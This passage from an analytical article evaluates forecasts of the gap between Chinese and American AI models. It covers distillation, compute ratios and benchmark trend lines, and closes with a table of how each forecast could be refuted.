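In late November, Ahmed warned in a headline that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and blamed export controls, Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The figure comes from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. According to Parekh, it originated in internal discussions in October, when DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap could widen to nine months, from about three to six, if American companies blocked distillation completely.

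The researchers were therefore estimating only the effect of distillation, a month before the chip rule. It is a mistake to quote their figure as a forecast of the rule's effects.

Their estimate is plausible, though the public has it only third-hand. In the lag formula, an extra three to six months corresponds to about two to four times less effective compute. Epoch separately estimated that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by "several times", which roughly agrees. DeepSeek also has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much Chinese companies learn from American models, since it has denied copying reasoning from OpenAI's.

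Nine months would also be a smaller change than the headline suggests. In May, CAISI had already estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. On 12 November, the writer Dan Wang put the current American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. So a reporter could announce a nine-month gap by choosing a different measure, even if nothing had changed.

The DeepSeek researchers gave no date or measure, so their forecast can't be scored as it stands. A fair version would use Epoch's index to measure the Chinese models that set records in the second half of 2027. The researchers would have been wrong if those models were still within six months of the frontier and American companies had clearly stopped distillation. But it would be hard to show that distillation had stopped. Parekh reports that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in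 their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts, which makes copying harder but not impossible.

### Ten times the computing power

In December 2026, the Institute for Progress put the computing power of the top five American developers at ten times that of their Chinese counterparts at the end of the year. This forecast has a date and a measure, and it concerns computing power rather than a lead in AI capability.

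The institute's earlier forecast shows how much such ratios depend on policy. IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a version of its Blackwell chip. Neither condition came about, so neither figure can be scored. Both also counted chips obtained in one year, so they aren't directly comparable with the December figure.

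The table uses the lag formula, with the same growth rates as before, to convert the ratios published in late 2026 into lags. A reader who saw only a tenfold advantage might conclude that China is far behind.

| Source | What it compares | Ratio | Lag from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack | A leading American developer and a Chinese one | 3.5 | 6 months |
| Freedom Frequency | The two countries | 7 | 9 months |
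| Parrack | The two countries | 9 | 10 months |
| Institute for Progress | Top five developers in each country | 10 | 11 months |

The first row is closest to the measured lag of about six months, but that may be a coincidence. If distillation gives Chinese developers a threefold saving, a 3.5-fold deficit should put them less than a month behind. So either at least one of those two figures is wrong, or Chinese developers are using their chips less efficiently than American ones.

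Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also converts computing power into research speed, estimating that a developer with 3.5 times its rival's compute might do research 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so in this range a developer would need about four times the compute to double its speed.

The gap between the United States and China on Epoch's index was about five points in both May 2025 and July 2026. The American frontier has gained about 14 points a year, so if American research were already 1.9 times as fast, China would gain only about seven and the gap would widen by seven points a year. Parrack's estimate may fit the future better, because AI has only recently begun to do much of the research, and followers may find it harder to copy from now on. The estimate also supports his own argument that the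 United States has room to slow down because its compute advantage is so large.

### Trend lines into 2027

In July 2026, scaling01 drew trend lines for Chinese and American AI capabilities. The lines cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never cross on Epoch's. Elsewhere, the same article puts the Artificial Analysis crossover in early 2027, so the date is a rough estimate.

The Artificial Analysis index has a maximum of 100, which slows a leader's score gains near the top. After stretching the scale to remove that effect, scaling01 found that Moonshot and Zhipu had still improved faster than the American companies at their peak, so the maximum doesn't fully explain the projected crossover.

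The forecast of "never" depends heavily on Anthropic. scaling01 calculated that Anthropic's best score on Epoch's index was rising by 25 points a year, compared with 16.2 for Zhipu, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. Without one model, Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to estimate, Anthropic's rate fell to 18.1, which is still the fastest but only 1.9 points above Zhipu's. Zhipu was also improving faster than OpenAI.

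The trend would also break if American companies slowed down. Parrack notes that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have called for slower development at the frontier, and that OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns. A long enough pause would let Chinese models catch up without improving any faster than they do now.

On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 also forecasts that Moonshot will overtake Anthropic in February 2027. But Moonshot reportedly doesn't expect to release K4 until mid-2027, so the forecast can come true only if Moonshot improves K3 enough by February.

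### When Chinese models will match Mythos Preview

The most precise of these forecasts is about when Chinese models will reach 161 points on Epoch's index, the score that scaling01 estimated for Mythos Preview.

| Whose trend | Central date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Zhipu | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
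| All Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |

The best Chinese score in Epoch's September data is Kimi K3's 157.3, which is 3.7 points short of the 161 needed. At its average pace, Moonshot would have closed that gap by late October, but scores rise only when a company releases a model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.4, which came out on 23 November, are newer models that could reach 161.

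The forecast is not yet due, but the central dates for the two companies look optimistic. Moonshot would need a much better model within three weeks. Zhipu's date matches the company's own target for GLM-5.5, which may slip. The March date for all Chinese models is late enough to allow for both delays.

scaling01's range is probably too narrow because it treats 161 as exact, when the estimate itself has a range of 158 to 166. Starting from K3's score and moving at Moonshot's pace, a Chinese model would have reached 158 in early August 2026 but wouldn't reach 166 until early March 2027. That uncertainty alone spans seven months. Using Claude Fable 5 as the threshold would be fairer, since Epoch has tested it and it scored about the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview.

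A little evidence suggests that people who follow the index closely can predict it. Before Epoch published K3's score, scaling01 guessed 156 to 157, another commentator, Teortaxes, guessed 157 to 158, and scaling01's community guessed 158 to 159. The result, 157.3, was within a point of all three ranges. But guessing an existing model's score is much easier than guessing when the next model will appear.

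### Bloomberg's forecast for 2030

In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence also made a forecast for 2030, and it is among those who expect the gap to narrow or reverse. That month it estimated a 3% gap using LiveBench, a benchmark on which the top models may all score close to full marks by 2030.

Each of the estimate's last two falls also followed a single release. Extending those falls to 2030 means assuming that Chinese companies will keep making such gains with less access to American chips and models. Justin Lin, who put the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead below 20%, knew the industry from the inside and had no obvious reason to understate its chances, so his forecast deserves more weight than an extrapolation of LiveBench scores.

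### What would count against each forecast

The forecast about Mythos Preview is the most useful of these because readers will be able to tell by a certain date whether it failed. The tenfold compute ratio is probably roughly right, but it is a poor guide to the lag. The nine-month figure is plausible only as a conditional forecast, and the forecast of a crossover in late 2027 deserves the least trust.

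| Forecast | Date and measure | Forecaster's interest | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress: tenfold American advantage | End of 2026, computing power of the top five developers | Has warned that selling Blackwell chips to China would shrink the American lead | A later count that puts the ratio well below ten |
| Moonshot: a year or more between major releases | No date, and "major" is undefined | May want to lower expectations or weaken support for the rule | K4 in spring 2027, after Moonshot has lost its overseas chips |
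| DeepSeek researchers: gap widens to nine months | Neither | Their company gains nothing by admitting that distillation matters | Chinese record-setters within six months in late 2027, with distillation blocked |
| scaling01: Chinese models pass American ones | Late 2027, Artificial Analysis index | No obvious stake in chip policy | No Chinese model in first place by the end of 2027 |
| scaling01: Chinese models never pass American ones | No date, Epoch's index | No obvious stake in chip policy | A Chinese model clearly in first place |
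| scaling01: Chinese models match Mythos Preview | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027, Epoch's index | No obvious stake in chip policy | No Chinese model at 161 by 18 June 2027, or one there before 28 December 2026 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence: gap narrows or reverses | 2030 | Sells research to investors | A gap above 3% in 2030 on a comparable test |
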